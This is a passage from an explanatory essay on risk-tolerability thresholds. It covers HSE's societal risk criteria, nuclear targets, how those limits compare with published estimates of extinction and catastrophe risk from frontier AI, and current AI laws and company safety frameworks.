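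In 2001 HSE proposed a single point for such a chart, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion covers all the accidents that could happen at one major industrial site, so a company cannot meet it by assessing each storage tank separately.

HSE based the limit on studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the studies, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after some improvements. An official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous substances. HSE warned that the limit might not be valid for very different disasters, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

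Elected politicians therefore had a say in this limit, unlike most of the limits on individual risk. But they were deciding what to do about one group of existing installations that would have been expensive to close, so their decision is weak evidence of how much risk the public would accept from a new site elsewhere.

HSE's later guidance on major chemical sites, now withdrawn, extended the point into a line with a slope of −1. Under this limit, accidents that kill ten or more people may happen up to once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill 500 or more up to once in 50,000 years. A second line, 100 times lower, marks the top of the broadly acceptable region.

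Frequency multiplied by deaths is 0.01 everywhere on the upper line, so a site with only one possible accident may cause at most 0.01 expected deaths a year. One hundred neighbours each facing HSE's individual limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would produce that total. If more than 100 people share the risk equally, the line is stricter than the individual limit. Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, also found that the societal test is often stricter for high-hazard events. As safety consultants, they had seen many analysts use individual risk anyway, perhaps because it is easier to find in HSE's guidance.

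### A site that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose 1,200 people live on an estate beside a chemical works. A fire at the works would kill 2 of them, a gas release 60 and an explosion 200. For each accident, the third column of the table gives the combined frequency of all accidents that would kill at least as many people.

| Accident | Frequency | Frequency of at least this many deaths | Limit on HSE's line |
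|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, 2 deaths | 1 in 500 a year | About 1 in 400 | 1 in 200 |
| Gas release, 60 deaths | 1 in 2,000 a year | About 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Explosion, 200 deaths | 1 in 50,000 a year | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The expected number of deaths is 2/500 + 60/2,000 + 200/50,000 = 0.038 a year. Divided among 1,200 people, that is an average risk of about 1 in 32,000 a year, less than a third of HSE's limit for the public. A neighbour with three times the average risk would still be just inside the limit.

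The site fails the societal test because of the gas release. An accident that kills 50 or more people is expected once in 1,900 years, but HSE's criterion allows only one in 5,000 years. To meet the criterion, the company would have to make the gas release rarer than about once in 6,800 years or reduce the number of people it could kill.

New housing can push a site above the societal risk limit without changing anyone's individual risk. If developers doubled the number of homes on the estate, the gas release might kill 120 people instead of 60, but each resident would be no more likely to die. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment*, explained that HSE's planning advice considered how many people a new development would hold but not how many already lived nearby. A council could therefore approve several developments that were each acceptable but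 whose combined risk was not. At the time, HSE was testing maps that showed planners where the expected deaths were concentrated.

O'Donnell, an HSE official, reported that around 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded the 50-death criterion. Where a risk was purely societal, HSE's guidance on major chemical sites told inspectors to encourage cheap voluntary improvements but not to force companies to reduce it. But another guide for inspectors said companies had to take a precaution if either individual or societal risk made it reasonably practicable. The label "intolerable" was evidently less binding for societal risk than for individual risk. In June 2025, HSE said it was republishing its tolerability framework online and did not intend to change the principles.

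### The target for nuclear accidents

Nuclear sites have a stricter target. The 2014 edition of ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* sets limits on the total frequency of accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The basic safety level is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the basic safety objective is 1 in 10 million. HSE's line for other industries would allow an accident of that size once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the basic safety level for nuclear sites.

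Counting eventual deaths makes a large difference. If an accident gave a million people 2 millisieverts each, the linear no-threshold model would predict 100 fatal cancers, so each person's chance of dying from the accident would be 1 in 10,000. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 years, each person's annual risk would be 1 in a billion, a thousandth of HSE's broadly acceptable level. The risk would be well within an individual limit, but the accident would be right at the safety level.

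### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

Some specialists think a death in a disaster should count for more than a death in a small accident, which would justify a line with a slope steeper than −1. If HSE's line kept the same limit for accidents killing 50 or more but had a slope of −2, the limit for accidents killing 500 or more would fall from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500,000 a year. The limit for accidents killing five or more would rise from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50 a year, so a steeper line can weaken protection against smaller accidents.

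In *Criteria for Decisions on Acceptability of Major Fire and Explosion Hazards*, Rasbash thought the records of fatal fires showed an aversion to catastrophe, and he took this as support for giving extra weight to disasters that kill many people. But fires that kill hundreds of people may be rare simply because few buildings hold that many. HSE, in guidance it has since withdrawn, also told inspectors to give more weight to some severe hazards, such as a major explosion in a built-up area.

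A literature review for HSE, summarised by O'Donnell, found little evidence that the public objects to multiple deaths as such. People reacted more strongly to accidents that they particularly dreaded, that suggested future danger, or that they could blame on a company or the government. If a train crash reveals a signalling fault across the whole network, for example, people have good reason to be more alarmed than the death toll alone would justify. A second report found some support for considering the scale of an accident when making the final decision, but most opinion was against giving it extra weight in the risk estimate.

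Giving extra weight to deaths in disasters can also lead to more deaths overall. Suppose £10 million could prevent either five deaths in separate accidents or three deaths in disasters. A regulator that counted each disaster death twice would prevent the three disaster deaths, and two more people would die than if it had counted all deaths equally. Disasters can also overwhelm hospitals or destroy a community, and one that killed everybody would leave no later generations. A regulator can count those losses directly, and there is no reason to expect a fixed weight per death to match them.

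Weighting could also let a company lower its score by dividing up its risks, which O'Donnell called "salami slicing". Suppose one accident would kill 100 people once in 10,000 years. If harm rises with the square of the number of deaths, its score is 100² ÷ 10,000 = 1. Ten accidents that each kill ten people once in 10,000 years cause the same expected deaths but have a total score of only 0.1. Weighting also magnifies errors in the least certain estimates, which are those for the largest accidents.

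HSE came to prefer expected deaths to weighted scores when judging whether a site had done enough. This seems right for industrial accidents, because each person killed loses as much whether they die alone or with many others.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that limit lines of any slope are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. The chemical works in the example has 0.038 expected deaths a year and fails because its curve crosses the line at one point. A site whose curve stayed just below the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths would pass with nearly 0.075 expected deaths a year, almost twice as many.

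Evans and Verlander argue that regulators should instead minimise the average harm from accidents. A regulator could still give disasters extra weight when defining harm, but would have to state the weight openly. O'Donnell considered FN charts generally accepted as the best way to present societal risk, because they show whether the deaths would come from frequent small accidents or rare large ones. A regulator could use the chart to show this and still judge the site by its average harm.

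## What the thresholds imply for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and some of the people who build these systems think they could kill everyone. Regulators designed their thresholds for chemicals, factories and reactors, but individual risk can be calculated for this hazard too. Extinction would kill every person, so the probability of human extinction from AI is also each person's individual risk of dying that way.

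### From a ten-year probability to an annual risk

Forecasts about AI usually cover a decade or longer, whereas the UK limits are annual. If AI has a probability *p* of killing everyone within *T* years, and the risk is the same every year, the conversion is:

Annual risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)

If the chance of death over ten years is 10%, the chance of surviving the decade is 0.9. The tenth root of 0.9 is 0.9895, so the annual risk is 1.05%. That would roughly double a person's average annual chance of dying from any cause.

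The table compares this case and three smaller probabilities with the main thresholds. The US figure is a lifetime total, so it needs no conversion if the danger ends after ten years.

| Chance that AI kills everyone in ten years | Each person's annual risk | UK worker limit | UK public limit | UK "broadly acceptable" line | US one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 95 | 10 times over | 100 times over | 10,000 times over | 100,000 times over |
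| 1% | 1 in 995 | At the limit | 10 times over | 1,000 times over | 10,000 times over |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,995 | Passes | At the limit | 100 times over | 1,000 times over |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | Passes | Passes | 10 times over | 100 times over |

HSE's public limit applies to almost everybody, because its higher limit is for people with dangerous jobs. A 0.01% chance of death over ten years would match HSE's benchmark for new nuclear stations and EPA's ceiling for the most exposed person.

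The formula spreads the risk evenly over the decade, which may be wrong. If the whole 10% fell in the last two years, when AI was most capable, the risk in each of those years would be about 5%, or 500 times the public limit. If the risk continued at 10% a decade for 70 years, the lifetime risk would be 52%.

HSE's public limit also applies to one large plant, whereas these probabilities cover a whole industry. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* acknowledges this problem. A former ExxonMobil engineer wrote it for MIRI, which opposes building superintelligence. Even if ten companies contributed equally to a 10% risk, each would still impose about ten times the public limit.

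People do sometimes accept risks this large. The engineer notes that NASA allows up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. Flying 28 missions at that limit in ten years would carry a 10% chance of death, but astronauts volunteer to fly.

### What each threshold would allow

Reversing the calculation gives the highest ten-year probability that a threshold would permit. The last column shows that probability multiplied by a world population of 8.3 billion.

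| Threshold | Highest chance of everyone dying in ten years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| UK limit for workers | 1% | 83 million |
| UK limit for the public | 0.1% | 8.3 million |
| OSHA benchmark for significant risk | 0.1% | 8.3 million |
| EPA ceiling for the most exposed person | 0.01% | 830,000 |
| UK "broadly acceptable" line | 0.001% | 83,000 |
| US one in a million | 0.0001% | 8,300 |

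The US rows assume that the whole lifetime allowance falls within the ten years.

Regulators normally apply these thresholds to much smaller groups than the world's population. Across everyone alive, even the strictest threshold allows thousands of expected deaths. The mathematician Timothy Gowers also multiplies risk by population to describe the value of safety research. He calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives on average.

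One historical precedent for a limit on the risk of killing everybody comes from the Manhattan Project, when some scientists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to the account that MIRI reproduces, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the probability was above 3 in a million. With today's population, that would be about 25,000 expected deaths. Compton's limit falls between the last two rows of the table, and a 10% risk is about 33,000 times his limit.

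### Current estimates of the probability

The thresholds apply to the chance of death within a stated period, which few published estimates for AI give. The closest comes from Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as people intend. On 8 September 2026 Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned, without giving a probability, that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* added that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence, which could arise if AI built smarter versions of itself.

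Writers can easily lose track of the period a risk estimate covers. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but then restated the claim as a 10% chance by 2030, which would raise the annual risk from 1.05% to about 2.4%. Shendruk's main objection is that no data support the number, and Harford (2026) is similarly sceptical of such figures in *The problem with P(doom)*.

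*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists other well-known estimates without a time period. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said 10% to 20% in August 2026, but called any such number "a wild guess". Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, gives no number but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

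These people may also mean different things by "doom", which can refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. If Hinton's range referred to everyone dying, and the danger were spread over a century, the annual risk would be between 1 in 950 and 1 in 450, still 10 to 22 times the public limit.

Surveys usually define their questions more carefully. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026 estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its members gave separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

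Individual risk is the probability in each of these answers multiplied by the share of people who die. That share could be from 10% to 100%, so each answer gives a range. For example, the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2030 with rapid progress, or 0.22% a year over the four and a half years to the end of 2030. A person's annual risk is then 0.022% if a tenth of humanity dies and 0.22% if everyone does.

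Older exercises help show the range of opinion. Hadshar summarised a 2022 tournament that asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events, a similar question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise that brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5% for most wordings of the question and 10% for one.

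| Who and when | Question | Median answer | Annual risk as a multiple of the UK public limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 (one person) | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% | Over 100 |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2030 | 1% | 2 to 22 |
| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | Same | 0.08% | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | Same, by 2100 | 10% | 1.4 to 14 |
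| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | Same, by 2100 | 2% | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or something similar within 100 years | 5% | Up to 5 |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | Up to 29 |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Same | 0.12% | Up to 0.2 |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% | 1.6 to 16 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Same | 2.13% | 0.3 to 2.7 |

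If progress is rapid, the 2026 panel's estimates exceed the UK limit for the public even if the catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity. If progress is slow, whether they exceed it depends on how many people die. The sceptical group's estimate of 0.12% over the rest of the century is within the UK limit even if "existential catastrophe" means that everyone dies, but on that reading it exceeds the US thresholds. Because it is roughly a lifetime risk, it is 1,200 times the US floor and 12 times EPA's ceiling.

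In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. If it killed a tenth of humanity, each person's average risk of death from it would be about 1.2 in a million a year, just above the "broadly acceptable" line.

### Applying the societal limits to extinction

Individual limits do not account for everyone dying at once. HSE's societal limit for accidents killing 50 or more people is once in 5,000 years. Applied unchanged to extinction, it would permit a 0.2% chance in ten years, twice what the individual limit for the public permits. But applying it this way means counting the deaths of 50 people and of 8.3 billion as equally bad.

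The line that HSE later drew through this limit avoids that problem:

Permitted frequency = 0.01 ÷ number of deaths

For 8.3 billion deaths, the result is about 1.2 in a trillion a year, or once in 830 billion years. The permitted chance over ten years is 1 in 83 billion, and a 10% chance is about 8 billion times higher. The line is 83 million times stricter than the individual limit for the public because the two limits are equal when 100 people share the risk, and the world population is 83 million times larger.

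HSE never proposed using the line this way, and it said the 50-death limit applied directly only to major industrial sites. Extending the line to the whole world multiplies the number of deaths by 166 million, which is too large an extrapolation for "once in 830 billion years" to serve as a real standard. HSE's later guidance, since withdrawn, said Britain had adopted no other criterion for societal risk, so there is no official alternative.

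The nuclear target applies more directly, because it already covers any accident that kills 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. ONR's upper value of 1 in 100,000 a year would permit a 0.01% chance over ten years, and its lower value of 1 in 10 million a year would permit a one in a million chance. A 10% chance over the same period is about 1,000 times the upper value and 100,000 times the lower one. The target was set for nuclear accidents, but its upper value is ten times stricter than the individual limit, even without extrapolating to billions of deaths.

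HSE also left room to reject a hazard without calculating a frequency. In 2001 it wrote that society considers some consequences "too extreme, however small the likelihood". It acknowledged that there was no agreement on how much weight to give the fear of irreversibly harming future generations. Extinction is the clearest example of such harm, because it would prevent those generations from existing.

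### Disasters that kill thousands or millions

The individual limits have the opposite weakness when AI might cause a smaller disaster. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses AI to make a weapon that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If nobody can predict where in the world the attack will happen, each person's risk is 1 in 83 million a year, far below HSE's "broadly acceptable" line. Over 70 years, the risk adds up to 0.84 in a million, just below the US floor of one in a million.

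HSE's societal risk line would permit an accident of that size at most once in a million years, so this one is 10,000 times too likely. It would barely affect the result of an individual risk test, because a hazard that could strike anyone in the world has to kill 8,300 people a year on average to reach the "broadly acceptable" line, and 830,000 to reach the limit for the public.

The 2026 panel also considered an event similar to the one covered by HSE's 50-death limit. Its members estimated the chance that, before the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be an AI error in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

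The experts' figure is equivalent to about 3.9% a year, almost 200 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. That comparison is too harsh on AI, partly because an event could qualify by doing expensive damage without killing anyone, and partly because HSE's limit applies to a single site. If each of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were exactly at the limit, together they would have an accident killing 50 or more people about every four years. The experts expected one qualifying AI event worldwide about every 26 years. So whether AI exceeds the limit depends largely on whether a regulator treats it as one source of risk or as thousands.

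MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that 272 experts assessed 24 types of AI risk in late 2025. The experts thought that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. They thought five would still exceed 10% even with cost-effective precautions. The researcher Neil Thompson said that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at that level "as intolerable".

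That is true of the societal limits if the catastrophes are deadly, but it does not follow from the individual limits. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities. If every such catastrophe killed exactly a million people, each person's risk would be about 5.7 in a million a year, well inside HSE's tolerable band. But HSE's societal limit would allow a million deaths only once in 100 million years, and the estimated chance of a catastrophe is nearly 5% a year.

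### How far the probability must fall

A 10% chance of extinction in ten years would have to fall by a factor of 100 to reach the UK public limit, 10,000 to reach the "broadly acceptable" line and 100,000 to reach the US floor. The risk would be unacceptable by every individual-risk threshold at either 5% or 20%, so much of the public argument over the figure doesn't change that conclusion. Even if Hubinger had overestimated the risk fiftyfold, it would still be twice the UK public limit.

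Even someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate has only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, and that the risk is otherwise zero, should put the overall probability at 0.1%, which is the public limit. To call the risk tolerable, a sceptic therefore has to be more than 99% sure that the estimate is wrong.

MIRI's engineer roughly guessed that an international ban on superintelligence might cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a massive investment in alignment research by another factor of 10. Together they would reduce a 10% chance to between 0.1% and 0.01%, which is at or below the UK public limit. The engineer thought that even this would not meet Compton's standard.

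Even below the public limit, the ALARP duty would be very demanding with 8.3 billion people at risk. A 0.01% chance of extinction in ten years means 830,000 expected deaths. At the UK's value of about £1.8 million per death prevented, eliminating that risk would be worth about £1.5 trillion. Eliminating a 0.001% risk, the level at which HSE would normally stop pressing for improvements, would still be worth about £150 billion.

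## Whether such thresholds can govern AI

A regulator could apply a limit on individual risk to an AI company only if someone had estimated how likely its models were to kill people. Nuclear and aviation regulators already work with such estimates, and since 2024 several groups of researchers have proposed doing the same for AI. Existing AI laws specify how many casualties make a catastrophe but set no limit on its probability. Most companies set limits on their models' capabilities rather than on the risk the models pose.

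### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of a harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, at which a company must add safeguards or stop. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They advised companies to use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If estimates improved, companies could base more decisions directly on risk thresholds.

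Suppose a government applies HSE's limit for an industrial site to AI, so that AI may contribute to an attack that kills 50 or more people no more than once in 5,000 years. Suppose experts also estimate that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen would lead to one such attack every 100 years if anyone could use it freely. Safeguards would then have to prevent 98% of those attacks. An AI company could test each new model for this ability and release a model that has it only with safeguards of that standard. The company would not have to estimate the risk of every model, but the 98% would still depend on the experts' estimate.

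Other regulators make similar conversions. ONR turned an annual risk of one in a million into a radiation dose, and the FDA turned a lifetime risk into a concentration of a drug in meat, because people can measure doses and concentrations. Both agencies had a standard formula for doing this, but AI has no equivalent. For example, there is no accepted figure for how many deaths to expect from a model with a given score on a biology test.

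### Who would set the limits

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI companies together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the discussion, gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, that is once a century. Participants warned that such precise figures can hide the value judgements behind them.

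*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In those four industries, governments commonly weigh risks against benefits to decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show inspectors that their products are safe enough. In AI, companies mostly set their own rules. Numerical limits are less central to the older industries than this contrast might suggest. Behrens and Özcan themselves note that such limits play a smaller part in British nuclear regulation, and the NRC does not require each American plant to prove that it meets the agency's safety goals.

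HSE's three bands have some support among AI experts. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues questioned 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024. The table gives their average answers on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Risks above some threshold should count as unacceptable | 1.25 |
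| Risks below another threshold should count as broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model | 1.22 |
| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Thresholds from other safety-critical industries are a suitable basis | 0.61 |
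| The risks people accept in everyday life are a suitable basis | −0.02 |
| AI companies alone should set the thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents were evenly balanced on whether a company should automatically have to hold back a model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates. They were also neutral about basing AI limits on everyday risks, but favoured borrowing limits from other industries. The last two positions are hard to reconcile, because HSE based its limits largely on risks that people in Britain already faced.

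Respondents from private companies were less supportive than others of the central step in Koessler and colleagues' proposal, deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. Their average score was −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that its questions may have implied that they were.

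*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers would estimate the probability and size of each harm, independent experts would audit the estimates, and a regulator would compare them with a limit set in advance before allowing a model's release. The paper leaves the choice of limit to policymakers.

### What laws and companies require now

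The European Union comes closest to requiring a risk threshold. AI companies can sign its code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits them to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria", judging whether a model meets them, and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. Each company writes its own criteria and may define them by capabilities, without giving a probability. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules began on 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

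The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), adds that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". This standard is closer to the British reliance on good practice than to a numerical limit. It may also be stricter than the British approach, because ONR's inspectors do not demand the best precautions available.

Two American state laws set a minimum size for a catastrophe. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and applies them to a single incident. The original version of the New York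 law set the level at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

HSE's limit for industrial sites also starts at 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency. The state laws use only the word "material" and don't specify how likely the deaths must be, just as the Occupational Safety and Health Act didn't specify how much risk was too much. A 1 in 100 chance of killing 60 people is surely material and a 1 in a billion chance surely isn't, but neither law sets a threshold between them. That threshold matters much less than it did in the OSHA cases, because both laws mainly require disclosure. Companies must publish how they identify dangerous capabilities and what they do about them, but Cooley noted that neither law imposes prescriptive limits on releasing a model.

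Company policies are similarly vague about probability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that these policies keep risks "within tolerable levels". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against the practices of older high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. The reviewers work for SaferAI, whose own risk management model supplied the criteria, so the low scores partly reflect a disagreement about method, although readers can check for themselves whether a policy contains a number.

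*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) found that companies still usually used capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. MIRI's reliability engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. Companies often revise their policies, but there is no sign that any now states a maximum probability for a given number of deaths.

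### Estimates without failure data

An engineer can estimate how often a type of valve sticks because thousands of them have been in use for years. AI has not yet caused a disaster on the scale these limits address, so any estimate of the probability of one is partly opinion. A good safety record will not remove this uncertainty soon. The arithmetic that Mantel and Bryan used for mice without tumours also works for years without a catastrophe. Showing with 99% confidence that the annual risk is below 1 in 10,000, the UK limit for the public, would take about 46,000 such years.

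Some participants at the summit replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. Nuclear engineers estimated the risk of an accident without a long record of meltdowns. As Touzet and colleagues explain, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 traced the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and combined the probability of each step. But those engineers had data on pumps, pipes and human error, whereas an AI model has no separate parts that anyone can test individually.

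Researchers can still divide a disaster into steps. For deliberate misuse, Touzet and colleagues cite this formula:

Probability of harm = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose tests show that a model can help somebody make a weapon, so the first term is 1. If there is a 2% chance each year that somebody tries, and a 5% chance that the attempt kills 50 or more people, the annual risk is 1 in 1,000, five times HSE's limit. If the chance of an attempt is only 0.2%, the risk is 1 in 10,000, half the limit. The chance of an attempt therefore determines whether the risk exceeds the limit in this example, and laboratory tests provide very little evidence about it, though they provide a good deal about whether the model can help.

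Structured questioning can make the missing numbers less arbitrary. In one study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts estimated how likely attackers would be to complete one step of an attack if they had access to an AI model that could perform tasks of a given difficulty, and repeated the estimate for increasingly difficult tasks. The estimates were still opinions, but other people could challenge each one and revise it as evidence arrived.

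The lack of data is a good reason not to let a numerical threshold decide close cases, but a weaker reason to have no threshold at all. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten cannot separate a risk of 1 in 8,000 from one of 1 in 12,000, but it can show that a risk of 1 in 100 is above a limit of 1 in 10,000. Regulators already use estimates this rough for chemical plants and carcinogens. A company that uses only capability thresholds also relies on a judgement about risk, but leaving that judgement unstated makes it harder to criticise.

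When the evidence is poor, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone and a 90% chance that it would be harmless. Taken literally, the "more likely than not" rule from the Benzene decision would prevent the official from acting, although the overall risk is 100 times OSHA's benchmark. If the developer instead had to prove that the risk was below the benchmark, as a nuclear operator must prove its plant safe, it could not build the system on the same evidence.

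Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes more sense when the harm is irreversible, because a regulator that had to wait for proof might get it only from the disaster itself. But if this rule applied to every model, it would also block many harmless ones because no one could show that their risk was below 1 in 10,000. A capability test can limit this problem by exempting models that are clearly too weak to cause a catastrophe.

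The US Navy uses almost no probability estimates when it certifies that a submarine's hull will stay watertight, because nobody can check them. Its SUBSAFE programme accepts only evidence that somebody can verify, such as tests of the hull and records of the materials. Touzet and colleagues want proof of this kind for the gravest AI risks, because they think the probability of those risks "must be zero". They concede that nobody can supply such proof for today's models. Even SUBSAFE promises only "maximum reasonable assurance", and a demand for zero risk could, like the Delaney Clause, fail to distinguish trivial dangers from serious ones.

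### The lives AI might save

A limit on added risk leaves out the deaths that AI prevents. If medical advances from AI cut the average annual risk of death, about 1 in 100, by a tenth, that risk would fall by 1 in 1,000. If the AI industry also imposed a 1 in 2,000 annual risk of death, that added risk would be five times the UK limit for the public, but people would still be safer overall.

The British framework considers benefits only for risks below its upper limit. HSE thought no ordinary benefit could justify a risk above it. Large cuts in mortality would be more than an ordinary benefit, so a government could reasonably choose a higher limit for AI than for a chemical plant. Respondents to the 2024 survey moderately supported basing risk thresholds on costs and benefits, with an average score of 0.59. If the government weighs costs and benefits when it sets the limit, a company cannot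 use its own optimistic forecasts to justify each new model.

The benefits also count in favour of a risk only if people must take the risk to get them. If a safer method would produce the same medicines a year later, waiting would mean losing one year of those benefits, equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for each person. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.8%. This comparison counts only people now alive, and including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting. The case would be much weaker if the delay did little to make AI safer, or if less careful developers used it to catch up.

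### Several developers and one total

HSE's limit for the public applies to each large plant separately, which works reasonably well because few people live near several of them. Everyone in the world is exposed to every AI developer that could cause a global catastrophe, so a limit on each company would not limit each person's total risk.

Radiation protection partly solves the problem of risks adding up across sources. The recommended maximum public dose from any one planned source is less than a third of the UK's legal limit, which leaves room for doses from other sources. A regulator could similarly set a total of 1 in 10,000 for AI and allow ten developers 1 in 100,000 each. It would have to reduce the shares whenever a new company entered the market. It also could not enforce them on companies abroad, which is one reason for international limits. Survey respondents favoured such limits,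 with an average score of 1.14.

Dividing up the total would still not account for how developers affect one another. A company that releases a powerful model may push its rivals to cut short their safety tests, so its decision contributes to the risk from their models. Companies' own estimates are unlikely to include this effect.

Many companies now measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that companies choose different baselines. Stelling and colleagues found that several compare themselves with competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. For example, if each new model raises the existing risk by 10%, every company can truthfully report a small increase, but after 25 models the risk is nearly 11 times what it was.

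If a rival's model already gives criminals the same help, withholding a second one protects few people. That may justify one company's decision to release its model, but not a rule for the industry, because a regulator can restrict both models. New York's law partly addresses this. It excludes the risk from information already available in a similar form from a source other than another foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A company can therefore use a textbook as its baseline, but not a competitor's chatbot.

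### Companies that estimate their own risk

A developer that would lose billions by delaying an AI model has a strong reason to find that its risk is just under the limit. Survey respondents worried about this more than about almost anything else. On average, they gave 1.54 to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and 1.44 to the concern that companies may downplay risks to stay below them. OSHA's cadmium estimates depended heavily on the choice of risk model, which shows that even a familiar hazard can leave a lot of room to reach a preferred result.

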